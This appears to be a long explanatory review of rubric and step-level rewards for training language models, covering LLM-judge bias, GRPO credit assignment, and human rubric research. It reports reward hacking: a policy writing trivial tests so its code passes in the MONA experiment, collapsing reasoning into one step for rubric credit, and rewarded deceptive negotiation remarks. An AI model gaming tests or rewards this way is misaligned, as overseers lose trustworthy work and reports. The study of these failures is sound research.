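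The median judge showed less halo than the people when both scored the same American essays on the same traits. Sunkavalli measured halo by removing the part of each criterion score that the Rasch model could explain and correlating what was left. On one set of essays, the median judge had a halo of 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two people. On the other, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. An earlier comparison had suggested more halo in the judges, who averaged 0.26 while people averaged 0.15, but the judges had scored Brazilian essays and the people American ones.

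The people's figures also rose between the two analyses, although their scores had not changed, because the second analysis put people and judges in one model. The 11 judges largely determined what counted as general quality in that model, so a quality that people noticed and judges missed could have looked like halo in the people's scores. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved.

One remedy for halo is to score each criterion in a separate call. When six low-cost judges rescored 125 essays this way, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. This test is easier to interpret because it compares each judge with itself. Separate calls are therefore worth trying for step scores, though more independent scores are not necessarily more accurate.

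### Which errors cancel in training

In one common training method, which DeepSeek used for R1, the policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt. The grader scores each answer, and the reward depends on how far that score is above or below the group's average. Suppose four versions of the hospital argument deserve 4, 5, 6 and 7 out of 10. Their average is 5.5, so they earn −1.5, −0.5, +0.5 and +1.5. A grader that takes two points off every answer gives 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the rewards are the same.

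So the audit's 219-point spread may hardly matter here. It would matter if a trainer kept only answers above a fixed score, or if different judges scored different answers in the same group. A judge severe enough to give several answers the minimum score would also hide real differences between them.

With step-level rewards, a constant offset can favour answers with more steps. If a lenient judge adds one point to every step and the trainer adds up the step scores, a three-step answer gains three points and a five-step answer gains five. Adding up scores already favours splitting steps, and the offset makes this worse. The offset cancels again if the trainer averages the step scores or uses the lowest one.

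A judge's severity does not cancel if it varies with the quality of the answer. A judge who scores good and excellent answers almost the same gives the policy little extra reward for improving once its answers are good. Some trainers divide the rewards by the spread of scores within the group, which restores the size of the gaps if the judge compresses the whole scale evenly. But dividing also enlarges random errors by the same factor.

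Severity that varies with the kind of step is probably worse for arguments about values. Suppose a judge marks facts fairly but takes three points off any value judgement because it can't verify one. An answer that weighs the patient's interests in step 4 then loses three points that it would have kept by skipping the weighing. Comparing answers to the same prompt within a group therefore rewards the omission. A trainer could compare value judgements only with other value judgements, but would still need to require one in every answer.

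Halo does not cancel either. Suppose four steps deserve 8, 8, 2 and 8, and the judge scores each one halfway between what it deserves and the answer's average of 6.5. The scores become 7.25, 7.25, 4.25 and 7.25. The average is still 6.5, so comparisons of whole answers are unaffected, but the gap between the bad step and the others has halved from 6 to 3.

Sunkavalli's breakdown of the variance in the Brazilian scores gives a rough idea of how much error would remain in a group comparison:

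| Source of variance | Share | Comparing answers to one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 56.7% | What the trainer wants to measure |
| Differences between topics | 3.5% | Cancels |
| A judge's overall severity | 16.7% | Cancels |
| A judge's severity on a particular topic | 1.0% | Cancels |
| A judge's reaction to a particular essay | 14.3% | Remains |
| Variation between repeated calls | 7.8% | Remains, but averages out over calls |

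After the cancellations, one call to one judge has a reliability of 56.7 / (56.7 + 14.3 + 7.8), or 0.72. But the essays covered the full range of human scores, while several answers from one policy to one prompt are usually much more alike. If the differences in quality had only a tenth of that variance and the errors stayed the same size, reliability would be far lower:

| Scoring arrangement | Essays as varied as in the audit | Answers with a tenth of the variance |
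|---|---|---|
| One judge, one call | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| One judge, ten calls | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Ten judges, one call each | 0.96 | 0.72 |

The last column may be too pessimistic, because judges may also react more alike to similar answers. Even so, it is much better to use ten calls on ten different judges than on one judge, provided that every judge scores every answer in the group. Any preference that all the judges share still counts as quality in these figures. The audit gives reason to expect such preferences, since its judges had much in common but none had a correlation above 0.56 with the human scores.

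If the judge version changes during training, the average shift in scores cancels out as long as one version scores the whole group, though a trainer who tracks average scores could mistake a more lenient version for progress. But the differences between versions also varied from essay to essay, with standard deviations of 47 to 104 points. The audit's average figures suggest that variation between calls would account for only about 35 points. The new version therefore probably ranks some answers differently, which would change what training rewards. Keeping the same version throughout avoids this, although a rubric can still become outdated as the policy's answers change.

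## Training experiments with step-level rewards on open-ended tasks

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 used step scores as rewards to train models to write reports, hold conversations and judge other models' answers. These tasks have no answer key, so most of the experiments relied on a judge model's assessments instead. Many used a judge model again to measure whether training had worked.

### Rewarding a whole answer or one part of it

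Most of these experiments use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method DeepSeek used for R1, which compares each answer with a group of answers to the same prompt, often eight. The result of the comparison is the answer's "advantage":

advantage = (score of the answer − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes the words of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all eight answers get the same score, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

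In the basic method, every word of an answer shares the same advantage. Suppose a policy writes four drafts of a two-section report and a judge scores each section from 0 to 5. A trainer can calculate one advantage from each draft's average score, or a separate advantage for each section:

| Draft | Section scores | Average | Advantage of whole draft | Advantage of section 1 | Advantage of section 2 |
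|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 and 2 | 3.0 | 0 | +1.4 | −0.8 |
| B | 3 and 3 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 and 5 | 3.5 | +1.4 | −1.4 | +1.6 |
| D | 3 and 2 | 2.5 | −1.4 | 0 | −0.8 |

With a single advantage per draft, training reinforces draft C's weak opening because a strong second section follows it, and doesn't reinforce draft A's good opening. These errors cancel out over many groups, but slowly, because each section contributes only part of the variance in the total score. If a report has four sections whose scores vary equally and independently, each contributes a quarter.

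Computing a separate advantage for each section also has a drawback. An opening that defines its terms well can improve the second section, but a reward based only on the opening doesn't reflect that improvement.

### Paragraph rewards for research reports

*Breaking the Long Horizon* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of reward on long research reports. The training set contained 1,378 report outlines on 80 subjects, each with three to six sections. The policy received the question, the outline and the preceding text, and wrote eight versions of the next section. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each version from 0 to 5 on adherence to the section title, coherence with the preceding text, and relevance to the question. The reward was the average of the three scores. None of the criteria covered factual accuracy.

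Xu and colleagues call these units paragraphs, but they averaged about 1,500 tokens, or roughly a thousand words. In training, the preceding text came from a reference report, so the policy never had to continue from a weak opening of its own.

Other versions of the policy received one overall score for the whole document, or one overall score per paragraph. A further comparison used no training and simply picked the best of eight reports from the original model. The table gives overall scores out of 100 on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research questions:

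| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 29.49 | 35.85 | 26.09 |
| No training, best of eight reports | 34.80 | 35.92 | 26.85 |
| One score per document | 33.42 | 36.03 | 27.60 |
| One score per paragraph | 34.55 | 36.48 | 29.55 |
| Three criteria per paragraph | 35.61 | 38.84 | 31.16 |

Scoring each paragraph on three criteria gave the best results for all three models, and Xu and colleagues report that it also came first on WritingBench, a broader writing benchmark. Moving from one score per document to one score per paragraph added 1.13 points for Qwen3-8B, 0.45 for Qwen3-32B and 1.95 for Llama. Replacing the single paragraph score with three criteria added a further 1.06, 2.36 and 1.61 points, respectively. The criteria therefore accounted for about five-sixths of the total gain for Qwen3-32B, the largest model, and about half for the other two.

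Xu and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to better credit assignment, meaning that each paragraph is rewarded for its own quality. The Qwen3-32B results fit this poorly. They also can't show whether the criteria work only at the level of paragraphs, because no version of the policy learned from whole documents scored on the same three criteria:

| Qwen3-32B | One overall score | Three criteria |
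|---|---|---|
| Whole document | 36.03 | Not tested |
| Paragraph | 36.48 | 38.84 |

The closest substitute is a version of Qwen3-8B whose paragraphs were each scored on the three criteria, with the scores added up into one reward for the document. It scored 34.16 on DeepResearch Bench, compared with 33.42 for the version trained on an overall document score and 35.61 for the version with separate paragraph rewards. By this comparison, about two-thirds of the gain came from rewarding paragraphs separately. On WritingBench, the overall score led to 63.7, the added-up scores to 68.8 and separate rewards to 70.6, so about three-quarters of the gain came from the more detailed scoring.

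### How robust the paragraph result is

Removing any one of the three criteria from the Qwen3-32B reward lowered the score, to 36.36 without adherence, 36.04 without coherence and 35.03 without relevance. All three results are below the 36.48 achieved with a single overall score as the reward, and the last is below the untrained model's 35.85. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument could explain this, since a policy rewarded for two qualities may do worse on a third that an overall score would have covered at least roughly. A trainer who can't name all the important qualities may do better with an overall score.

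The number of paragraphs also mattered a great deal. When the researchers varied it for Qwen3-8B, the scores were:

| Paragraphs per report | Overall score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 34.26 |
| 4 | 35.64 |
| 6 | 36.95 |
| 8 | 33.20 |
| 10 | 33.58 |

The model scored highest with six paragraphs, above its 35.61 in the main comparison. That main score is close to the score with four paragraphs, which is about the average number in the training outlines (4.2). With eight paragraphs, the score fell slightly below the 33.42 for a document reward. Where the text was divided therefore made a larger difference than whether rewards were given per paragraph or per document. Some of the variation may be chance, since the results are reported without margins of error.

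A more serious problem is that Gemini 2.5 Flash both supplied the training rewards and scored the benchmark. This can favor some methods over others, although Xu and colleagues argue that any bias in the judge affects all the methods equally. A method that teaches the policy the judge's preferences more efficiently will also teach it more of the judge's biases, and the judge will then score the policy's outputs higher for reflecting them.

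They rescored the Qwen3-8B reports with a Qwen model as a second judge. The methods ranked in the same order, but paragraph rewards' lead over document rewards shrank from 2.19 points to 1.19. Gemini's score for insight had risen from 22.73 before training to 29.56 after it, while the second judge's score barely changed, from 31.47 to 31.46. The second judge's overall score still rose by 2.25 points, which is hard to reconcile with its four component scores, none of which rose by more than 0.82.

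Three people also ranked the reports from the untrained model, the document-reward model and the paragraph-reward model for all 100 questions, without knowing which model wrote which. The published mean ranks are 2.72, 2.41 and 1.84, where lower is better. These can't all be right, because they add up to 6.97, and the means must add up to 6 when every complete ranking uses the ranks 1, 2 and 3.

The paper also gives the share of direct comparisons that each model won, and these figures are consistent. Paragraph rewards beat document rewards 56% of the time and the untrained model 60% of the time, and document rewards beat the untrained model 56% of the time. A model's mean rank is 1 plus its rate of losses to each rival, which gives:

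- paragraph rewards: 1 + 0.44 + 0.40 = 1.84
- document rewards: 1 + 0.56 + 0.44 = 2.00
- untrained model: 1 + 0.60 + 0.56 = 2.16

People probably preferred the paragraph-reward model, but by much less than the published ranks suggest. If the 300 comparisons were independent, a win rate of 56% would be about two standard errors above chance. But the comparisons came from three people reading the same 100 sets of reports, so the evidence is weaker.

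Paragraph rewards also made training more stable. The model trained with document rewards collapsed after about 80 steps. A penalty for moving too far from the original model prevented the collapse, but the model soon stopped improving. On Qwen3-8B, training with paragraph rewards reached the target score in 4.4 hours, while training with document rewards was still unstable after 5.6 hours. These gains in speed and stability depend less on the judge's preferences than the benchmark scores do, although the target score also depended on the judge.

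### Adding up criteria or asking for one rating

When Xu and colleagues replaced three criteria with one overall score, they changed both what they asked the judge to consider and how the scores were combined. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sets out a cleaner comparison, in which the judge always has the full rubric. Under "explicit aggregation", the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts:

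reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Under "implicit aggregation", the judge reads all the criteria and their importance, then gives one overall rating.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that under the formula, meeting easy criteria can make up for failing a critical one. Suppose a rubric for the hospital argument gives 5 points for stating the policy correctly, 3 for weighing the patient's interest in knowing against her worry, and 2 each for naming the drug, mentioning the nurse and closing politely. An answer that gets the policy wrong but meets every other criterion earns 9/14, or 0.64. An answer that handles the policy and the weighing well but leaves out the three easy items earns 8/14, or 0.57. If both are in the same group, training favours the answer that gets the policy wrong.

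A judge giving one overall rating could recognise that the false policy undermines the rest. But nobody would know how much weight it gave each criterion, and an elegant style could influence the whole rating. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes an intermediate method, in which the judge treats several criteria as one item and gives credit only if the answer meets them all. Grouping the policy with the weighing would give the first answer 6/14 and leave the second at 8/14. The trainer still has to decide which criteria belong together, which for a moral argument means judging what matters.

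Neither way of combining the criteria assigns credit to individual steps. Even if a judge decides that an answer states the policy correctly, the trainer might not reward the sentence that states it.

### Step rewards backed by a known answer

In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) linked each criterion to a particular step, but on mathematics problems with known answers. They first used a language model to check every step of 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B. In solutions with the right answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and half of these solutions contained at least one wrong step. In solutions with the wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were right. A single reward for the whole solution reinforces the wrong steps in solutions with the right answer and discourages the right steps in the others.

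To write the rubrics, GPT-5 solved each of about 16,500 problems several times. The researchers sorted the solutions by their answers, and GPT-5 compared the right ones with the wrong ones to identify expected steps, common mistakes and especially good ideas. During training, a smaller judge model decided which criteria a solution met and at which step. The advantage of each word then had two parts:

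advantage = (answer reward − group average) / standard deviation + (rubric score of the step − group average for that step) / standard deviation

The first part is the same for the whole solution and depends almost entirely on whether the final answer is right. The second applies only to the words of one step.

The known answer limits the damage from a bad step score. For example, suppose two of eight solutions are right. Every word in those two gets +1.7 from the answer, and every word in the other six gets −0.6. Now suppose the judge wrongly praises step 3 of one failed solution and gives step 3 of the other seven the same lower score. The praised step gets +2.6 from the rubric, or about +2.1 in total, so training reinforces a bad step. But the other steps of that solution stay at −0.6, and step 3 of the two correct solutions still gets about +1.4.

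A single step can raise its overall advantage by exploiting the rubric, as in the example, so Xie and colleagues go too far when they say that no solution can. But the known answer does provide a steady incentive that the judge can't influence. A policy that learned to raise the judge's scores while solving fewer problems would lose the answer reward, and researchers would notice its falling accuracy. For the hospital argument, a trainer would have only the rubric reward, or would have to replace the answer reward with somebody's opinion of the conclusion.

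The next table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The answer-only method is a refinement of GRPO. The two rubric methods used the same criteria, judge and training problems, so comparing them isolates the effect of credit assignment better than the study of research reports did.

| Training reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.40 | 54.63 |
| Answer only | 67.26 | 72.31 |
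| Answer and rubric, one reward per solution | 68.96 | 73.06 |
| Answer and rubric, with step rewards | 72.53 | 75.81 |

Step rewards raised scores by 3.57 and 2.75 points over training with one reward per solution. Most of the improvement over the untrained models came from rewarding the answer alone.

The method worked even with quite poor step scores. In a check by two of the authors, the judge agreed with people 89% of the time on whether a solution met a criterion, and 81% of the time on the step where it did so. With a much smaller judge, Qwen3-8B still reached 71.00. All the experiments kept the answer reward, so they don't show how well the method would handle poor step scores without it.

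Training can still fail when the correct answer is known and rewarded. When Xie and colleagues stopped comparing each step's rubric score with the group average for that step, the policy put all its reasoning into one enormous step that earned all the rubric credit. Its average accuracy was 56.76, not much better than with no training.

### What happened to the self-correction loops

Xie and colleagues also measured how often models got stuck repeating or revising their work. They sampled 32 solutions to each of 30 competition problems and counted a solution as looping if it contained more than 20 self-correction phrases, restarted its numbered steps, repeated a heading or duplicated more than 10% of its paragraphs.

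| Qwen3-8B | Looping solutions | Self-correction phrases per solution | Accuracy of looping solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.8% | 0.9 | 25.9% |
| One reward per solution | 48.1% | 25.4 | 24.2% |
| Step rewards | 26.5% | 14.8 | 42.5% |

They attribute the 48.1% to reward hacking, because the rubric gave credit for visible effort such as checking earlier work. But the untrained model looped more often, so training with one reward per solution did not raise the overall rate of looping. It did change the kind of loop, as the trained model used about 25 self-correction phrases per solution and the untrained model rarely used any.

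Step rewards reduced both figures, although the model still corrected itself far more often than before training. The table has no row for a model trained on answers alone, so it isn't clear how much of the self-correction came from the rubric. Rewarding correct answers can also encourage checking.

A separate check of reasoning quality is too small to settle much. Each model attempted each of the 30 problems once. The step-reward model got 14 right, and a judge found no faulty steps in those solutions. The model with one reward per solution got 12 right, and the judge found a faulty step in two of those.

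### Crediting the reasoning only when the result is good

When a task has no known answer, a trainer can still make credit for the reasoning depend on some judgement of the result. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this in training a judge model, which compares two answers to a question, writes a critique and picks the better one. Because there are only two choices, the judge will often be right for bad reasons.

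Their training data contained 60,000 comparisons in which one answer was labelled as preferred. For 12,000 of these, people had also written critiques. A second model learned from the human critiques to list the points that a good critique should cover, and a third checked which of them the judge had covered. The critique's score is

2 × correct points / (2 × correct points + missing points + 2 × misstated points)

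If a critique covers three of five points correctly, misses one and misstates one, it scores 6/9, or 0.67. If it omitted the misstated point, it would score 6/8, or 0.75, so the formula discourages guessing.

The judge gets −1 for output in the wrong format, 0 for choosing the wrong answer, and 1 plus a share of the critique score for choosing the right one. Li and colleagues give no credit for the critique when the choice is wrong because the judge might otherwise learn to write impressive critiques that have little to do with its verdicts.

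The method raised the average accuracy of a judge based on Gemma 3 12B to 70.32% across seven benchmarks, compared with 67.44% for training on verdicts alone. For a smaller Qwen judge, the figures were 69.22% and 65.93%. The Gemma judge's reasoning also improved, with 17% of its correct verdicts resting on unreliable critiques, compared with 26% without the critique reward. A policy trained with the improved judge did better on three further benchmarks than one trained with a verdict-only judge.

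The ablations, however, show that the results depend heavily on the list of points. When Li and colleagues trained the list-writing model on human critiques and then froze it, the Gemma judge's average fell to 66.68%, lower than with training on verdicts alone. In the full method, that model kept learning to write lists under which correct verdicts scored higher than wrong ones. Much of the benefit therefore came from the preference labels rather than from human critiques alone. No ablation gave process credit to wrong verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show whether withholding that credit was necessary.

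In *R²-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a similar condition for writing tasks. They observed that writing out reasoning before an answer helps much less with prose than with mathematics. Reasoning raised one Qwen3 model's score from 24.6 to 73.9 on a mathematics competition, but only from 78.2 to 79.1 on WritingBench. Models planned their writing but rarely checked or revised it.

The team therefore rewarded each passage in which the model reconsidered its draft. A passage received +1 if it identified a real problem, proposed a suitable revision and led to that change in the final text, and −1 otherwise. The average of these scores counted only if a judge found the final text at least as good as a reference text. With this process reward, a Qwen3-8B model's WritingBench score rose from 82.22 to 83.80 and its reasoning became about 20% shorter. On a Chinese-English translation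 test, accuracy rose slightly while fluency and appropriateness fell slightly.

The revision passages' score on the criteria the team had rewarded rose much more sharply, from 0.660 to 0.805 out of 1. Theory predicts such a gap between a rewarded measure and quality.

The rule can also give a tie a lower reward than a loss. A text earns 1 for beating the reference, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for losing. If the final text and the revision passages have equal weight, a text that ties but has only bad revision passages earns (0.5 − 1)/2, or −0.25, which is less than the 0 for a text that loses. Li and colleagues avoid this because their process credit is never negative.

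Under both rules, credit for moral or legal reasoning would depend on a disputed verdict. If a panel favoured telling the near-miss patient, a careful argument against telling her would get no credit for its reasoning, while a weaker argument for telling her could get some.

### Reconstructing the steps behind expert work

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *From Final Artifacts to Trajectories*, started from expert-written court judgments, financial reports and literature reviews in scientific papers. A model reconstructed a plausible sequence of searches, notes and drafts behind each document. The researchers kept sequences that scored well for matching the expert document, relying on the retrieved sources and following a coherent procedure, and then trained the model to imitate them. This method uses examples instead of rewards, but the team also trained on the same examples without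 the intermediate steps for comparison.

Including the steps raised scores on two legal reasoning benchmarks for all four models tested, by an average of 3.4 points on one and 2.0 on the other. This suggests that intermediate steps can help in law even when there is no record of how the judge reached the decision. But the model already had the judgment when it wrote the steps. If a court chose its conclusion first and its reasons afterwards, the method would teach an orderly argument for that conclusion rather than how the court reached it.

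### Sharing out the credit for a conversation

In conversation, the quality of a remark and the success of the whole can come apart. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, trained a model on simulated encounters such as negotiations, in which each party has a private goal. A language model rated how well the speaker achieved its goal. GPT-4o then read the complete conversation and gave every remark a score from 0 to 1 for its contribution:

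reward for a remark = goal score × contribution

If the goal score is 9, a remark with a contribution of 0.3 earns 2.7. In a failed conversation with a goal score of 2, an excellent remark with a contribution of 0.9 earns only 1.8.

The researchers also scored remarks on other qualities, including maintaining the relationship, seeking information and following social rules. They rescaled the scores for each quality from 0 to 1 and combined them in a weighted average. If they rescaled within each conversation, as the notation suggests, the goal score cancels out of the formula. The best remark in a failed conversation would then receive the same reward as the best remark in a successful one.

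The trained model had goal scores of 8.31 out of 10 on the full benchmark and 7.17 on its harder part, ahead of earlier methods. Yu and colleagues conclude from ablations that both the remark-level rewards and the additional qualities were necessary. They also found that different language models largely agreed on which remarks had contributed most, with rank correlations above 0.7. But a language model also gave the benchmark's goal scores, and the models could agree because they share preferences.

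Yu and colleagues give the example of a negotiator who gets a better deal by making a misleading claim. If contribution scores accurately reflected what caused the success, that claim would receive a high score. Better credit assignment would then reinforce the deception more precisely, unless the scores for other qualities outweighed that score.

### Approval instead of outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address this by not letting later success count towards the reward for a step. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for its own reward and for the rewards that follow it. Under MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, the credit is

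reward for the step itself + overseer's approval

The overseer, a person or a model, judges in advance how useful each step is likely to be. The policy can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

The Google DeepMind team tested this on a two-step programming task. A model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned one reward for writing correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well, and another if the program passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same expected output, and then a program that passed them. It earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on a better set of tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned a lower reward, but its programs did much better on those tests.

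Ordinary training in this experiment also rewarded each step separately, but that was not enough to prevent the problem, because the first step still got credit for making the second one easier. The same could happen in the hospital argument. If a model falsely described the policy as requiring disclosure in every case, its later steps would look stronger, so ordinary training could reinforce the false description. Under MONA, the reward for step 2 of the hospital argument would depend only on the overseer's judgment of that step.

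By this standard, the paragraph rewards in the study by Xu and colleagues are also short-sighted, since no paragraph gets credit for improving a later one. The mathematics method avoids this because every step shares in the reward for a correct answer. Sharing the final reward is reasonable when the answer key can't be manipulated, but riskier when the reward comes from a judge that an earlier step can mislead.

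MONA also rules out step labels based on what happened after the step, such as the continuation method used in mathematics. Farquhar and colleagues found that multi-step reward hacking can return if the overseer's approval depends on observed outcomes. This restriction matters less for subjective tasks, because a trainer usually has no reliable outcome to use.

The approach has two limits. A policy won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to understand, which is why Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the approach for the systems of early 2025. It also doesn't prevent a single step, such as a flattering reply, from winning approval it doesn't deserve. The researchers found that even rough approval could work well, but they could establish this only because their test tasks had a true score for comparison.

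## How students respond when they know the criteria

Students who know how examiners will score them can adapt their work to the scoring. In a 2002 experiment, McIlroy, Hodges, McNaughton and Regehr led some candidates in a clinical examination to expect a checklist and others to expect a global rating. Medical educators usually cite the study as evidence that candidates adjust their behaviour to the method they expect. Such adjustment is one reason experienced doctors' low checklist scores are hard to interpret.

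The design is useful because examiners can score both groups with both methods. Suppose, to use invented figures, that candidates who expect a checklist average 75% on the checklist and 60% on the global rating, while those who expect a global rating average 65% on the checklist and 70% on the global rating. If candidates were assigned to the groups at random, the groups should be about equally skilled, so each has probably shifted its effort towards the measure it expected. If the checklist group had instead scored higher on both measures, expecting a checklist would have led to better work overall.

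Most field evidence doesn't compare students who knew the criteria with students who didn't. Some of it describes only students who knew them, and some tests only whether a scorer can be fooled. If a text fools a scorer, students could gain by exploiting the scorer's weaknesses, but that isn't evidence that any of them do.

### Coursework and state writing tests

*Assessment as learning* (Torrance, 2007) examines post-school education and training in England. Tutors there made the criteria explicit, commented on drafts and helped students find evidence for each requirement. This helped students gain their qualifications, but Torrance argues that "criteria compliance" came to replace learning.

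The study is evidence that tutors as well as students changed their behaviour. It is weaker evidence that students learned less, because it had no comparable group working without explicit criteria. Without those criteria, some of the students might have dropped out or failed.

Critics of American state writing tests described a similar pattern in schools. Linda Mabry argued in her 1999 article "Writing to the Rubric" that rubrics designed to standardise scoring also standardise writing, because teachers teach what scorers reward. George Hillocks's 2002 book *The Testing Trap* supplied more evidence by comparing writing assessment in Illinois, Kentucky, New York, Oregon and Texas. He analysed the states' tests and scoring materials and interviewed teachers and administrators.

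In Illinois and Texas, students wrote an essay on a set topic in one sitting, and many teachers drilled the five-paragraph theme, which has an introduction listing three points, a paragraph on each, and a conclusion repeating them. In Kentucky, students assembled portfolios of several kinds of writing, and their teachers taught a wider range of writing.

Mabry's article is mainly an argument, while Hillocks's comparison shows that classroom teaching differed along with the test. But Kentucky scored its portfolios against published criteria too, so explicit criteria alone can't explain the formulaic essays elsewhere. Kentucky's students also had more time, more choice and more chances to revise, and the comparison can't show which of these mattered most.

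### Essay scorers that reward nonsense

Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested automated essay scorers with BABEL, a program that generates long, grammatical but meaningless essays. Perelman reports in *BABEL Generator* that the program's essays consistently received high scores on every platform tested. One platform was e-rater, made by the testing company ETS. It supplied one of the two scores for each essay in the Graduate Record Examination, a test for graduate school applicants.

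ETS researchers replied with *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018), which found that software could flag BABEL essays without adverse effects on a large set of essays written in good faith. They conceded that BABEL was only one gaming strategy and urged developers to widen the range of qualities their systems measure. A commentary published by NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, objected that ETS had set out to catch its critic's essays instead of improving the scoring, and that expert human readers could have caught them too.

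Perelman's tests show only that the scorers could be fooled, since no student wrote the essays. Few applicants could produce pages of BABEL prose in an exam, and a human reader would give it a low score. Students are more likely to respond in milder ways, such as padding their essays or memorising impressive phrases, but the tests don't measure how often they do this.

The tests do expose a weakness in how developers validated these systems. In an earlier chapter, *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Perelman notes that advocates first justified automated scoring by how closely it replicated human scores. But that agreement may not hold once writers know how the scorer works. If good writers tend to write more, a program that mostly counts words will agree fairly well with human readers. Once weak writers learn to pad their essays, the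 agreement will fall, even though the program hasn't changed.

### Sadler's case against preset criteria

Sadler (2009) argues in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* that no fixed list of criteria can capture the quality of complex work, so better criteria may not be the remedy. The argument applies to tasks with many good answers, such as essays, designs and clinical consultations.

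One reason is that every list leaves some criteria out. Published rubrics for essays commonly contain 6 to 12 criteria. Sadler compiled more than 50 from such lists, and the collection was still incomplete. A work may therefore be good because of something that no criterion mentions. Some omitted criteria matter only when a work breaches them. Nobody would give the hospital argument a mark for keeping other patients' records private, but an answer could fail just for quoting from another patient's file.

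Criteria also overlap. They may look distinct when a teacher writes them, but after scoring several, the teacher may find little left for the rest to describe. The redesigned Western Australian rubric replaced descriptions that overlapped in this way.

Sadler's other main objection concerns the way rubrics combine scores. Suppose two answers each receive marks out of ten for accuracy, weighing of interests and clarity:

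| Answer | Accuracy | Weighing | Clarity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 5 | 15 |

Adding up the scores treats A and B as equal. Only A passes if every criterion requires at least a 4, and only B passes if outstanding performance on any one criterion is enough. Sadler suggests that experienced assessors may use rules like these unknowingly, and may use different ones at different grade levels. For example, good presentation can't make up for a work that barely addresses the task.

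The value of one quality can also depend on another. A confident tone is a strength in an accurate answer and a fault in an inaccurate one. Six criteria form 15 pairs and 42 larger combinations, and an ordinary rubric doesn't account for any of them.

Assessors who notice a conflict between their overall judgement and the rubric total often adjust the criterion scores until the two agree. The scores then look like the reasons for the grade, although the assessor chose them to fit it. A student who works on the lowest-scoring criterion may therefore not be working on what lowered the grade.

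Teachers had noticed the conflict long before. Haswell and Elliot (2019), in *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985*, quote Stephen Wiseman, an English examiner who wrote in 1949 that analytic marking often failed to rank the obviously best essay first. Wiseman still thought analytic methods had clear advantages for teaching.

Sadler is right that a weighted sum can't represent every sound judgement, as the example of the confident tone proves. Sadler's evidence comes from conversations with academics and doesn't show how often this changes a grade. Sadler proposes a demanding test of any list of criteria, which is to look for outstanding works that don't excel on all of them, and for works that are strong on all of them but not of high quality. Counting both kinds in a large sample would show how serious the problem is.

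Holistic judgement may not do better. Sadler lists its known faults, including fatigue, bias and the influence of one piece of work on the grade of the next, and accepts that only further subjective judgement can verify it. Sadler still concludes that holistic appraisal, done properly, gives the truer picture because assessors can take more into account. But this also leaves them free to consider irrelevant things.

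### The defence of rubrics

Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, examined 93 passages from 27 critical publications. They found that, with few exceptions, the evidence behind the criticisms was "neither direct nor strong", and that several critics relied on anecdote or personal experience. Many critics also assumed that teachers use rubrics only for tests and final grades. According to a summary in the Chartered College of Teaching's *Revitalising rubrics*, most of the remaining objections disappear when teachers use rubrics formatively, to help students improve work in progress.

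This is a strong reply to claims that rubrics generally harm learning, but a weaker one to Sadler's point about sums, which doesn't depend on observing students. The formative defence is also a partial concession to the critics, because it doesn't address what happens when the scores carry rewards.

Defenders of rubrics have better evidence on achievement. *Effects of Rubrics on Academic Performance, Self-Regulated Learning, and self-Efficacy* (Panadero, Jonsson and colleagues, 2023) pooled 54 comparisons from 21 studies with control groups. On average, students who used a rubric scored 0.57 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.83). Small studies tended to report larger effects, which can mean that small studies with weaker results went unpublished. Correcting for moderate publication bias reduced the estimate to 0.45, and correcting for severe bias reduced it to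 0.33. At 0.45, the average student with a rubric would outperform about 67% of students without one.

The effects varied widely, with a 95% prediction interval (the range in which the effect in a new study should fall) from −0.56 to 1.70. If the true effects are normally distributed with the spread that Panadero and colleagues estimated, about one in six is negative. Effects on students' regulation of their own learning were smaller, averaging 0.23, with a confidence interval that included zero.

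### Were the outcomes scored with the same rubric?

A higher score is weaker evidence of learning if the assessor used the rubric that only one group had seen. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria worth one point each, and scores have a standard deviation of two points. If seeing the rubric leads every student in that group to include one element that the control group didn't know to include, the effect is 0.5 standard deviations. That is as large as the effect in the meta-analysis, although the students may have learned nothing except what the assessor wanted. The work may be better if the extra element is a reply to the best counterargument, but probably isn't if it is a sentence that restates the question.

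Panadero and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the effect may be larger because rubrics are also used to evaluate whether students have improved. None of the 11 characteristics they tested as explanations for the variation records whether the outcome was scored with the students' own rubric. Their rating of study quality favours validated tests over teacher-designed tasks, but combines this with ratings of several other features. The meta-analysis therefore can't show how much of the effect would remain on an independent measure.

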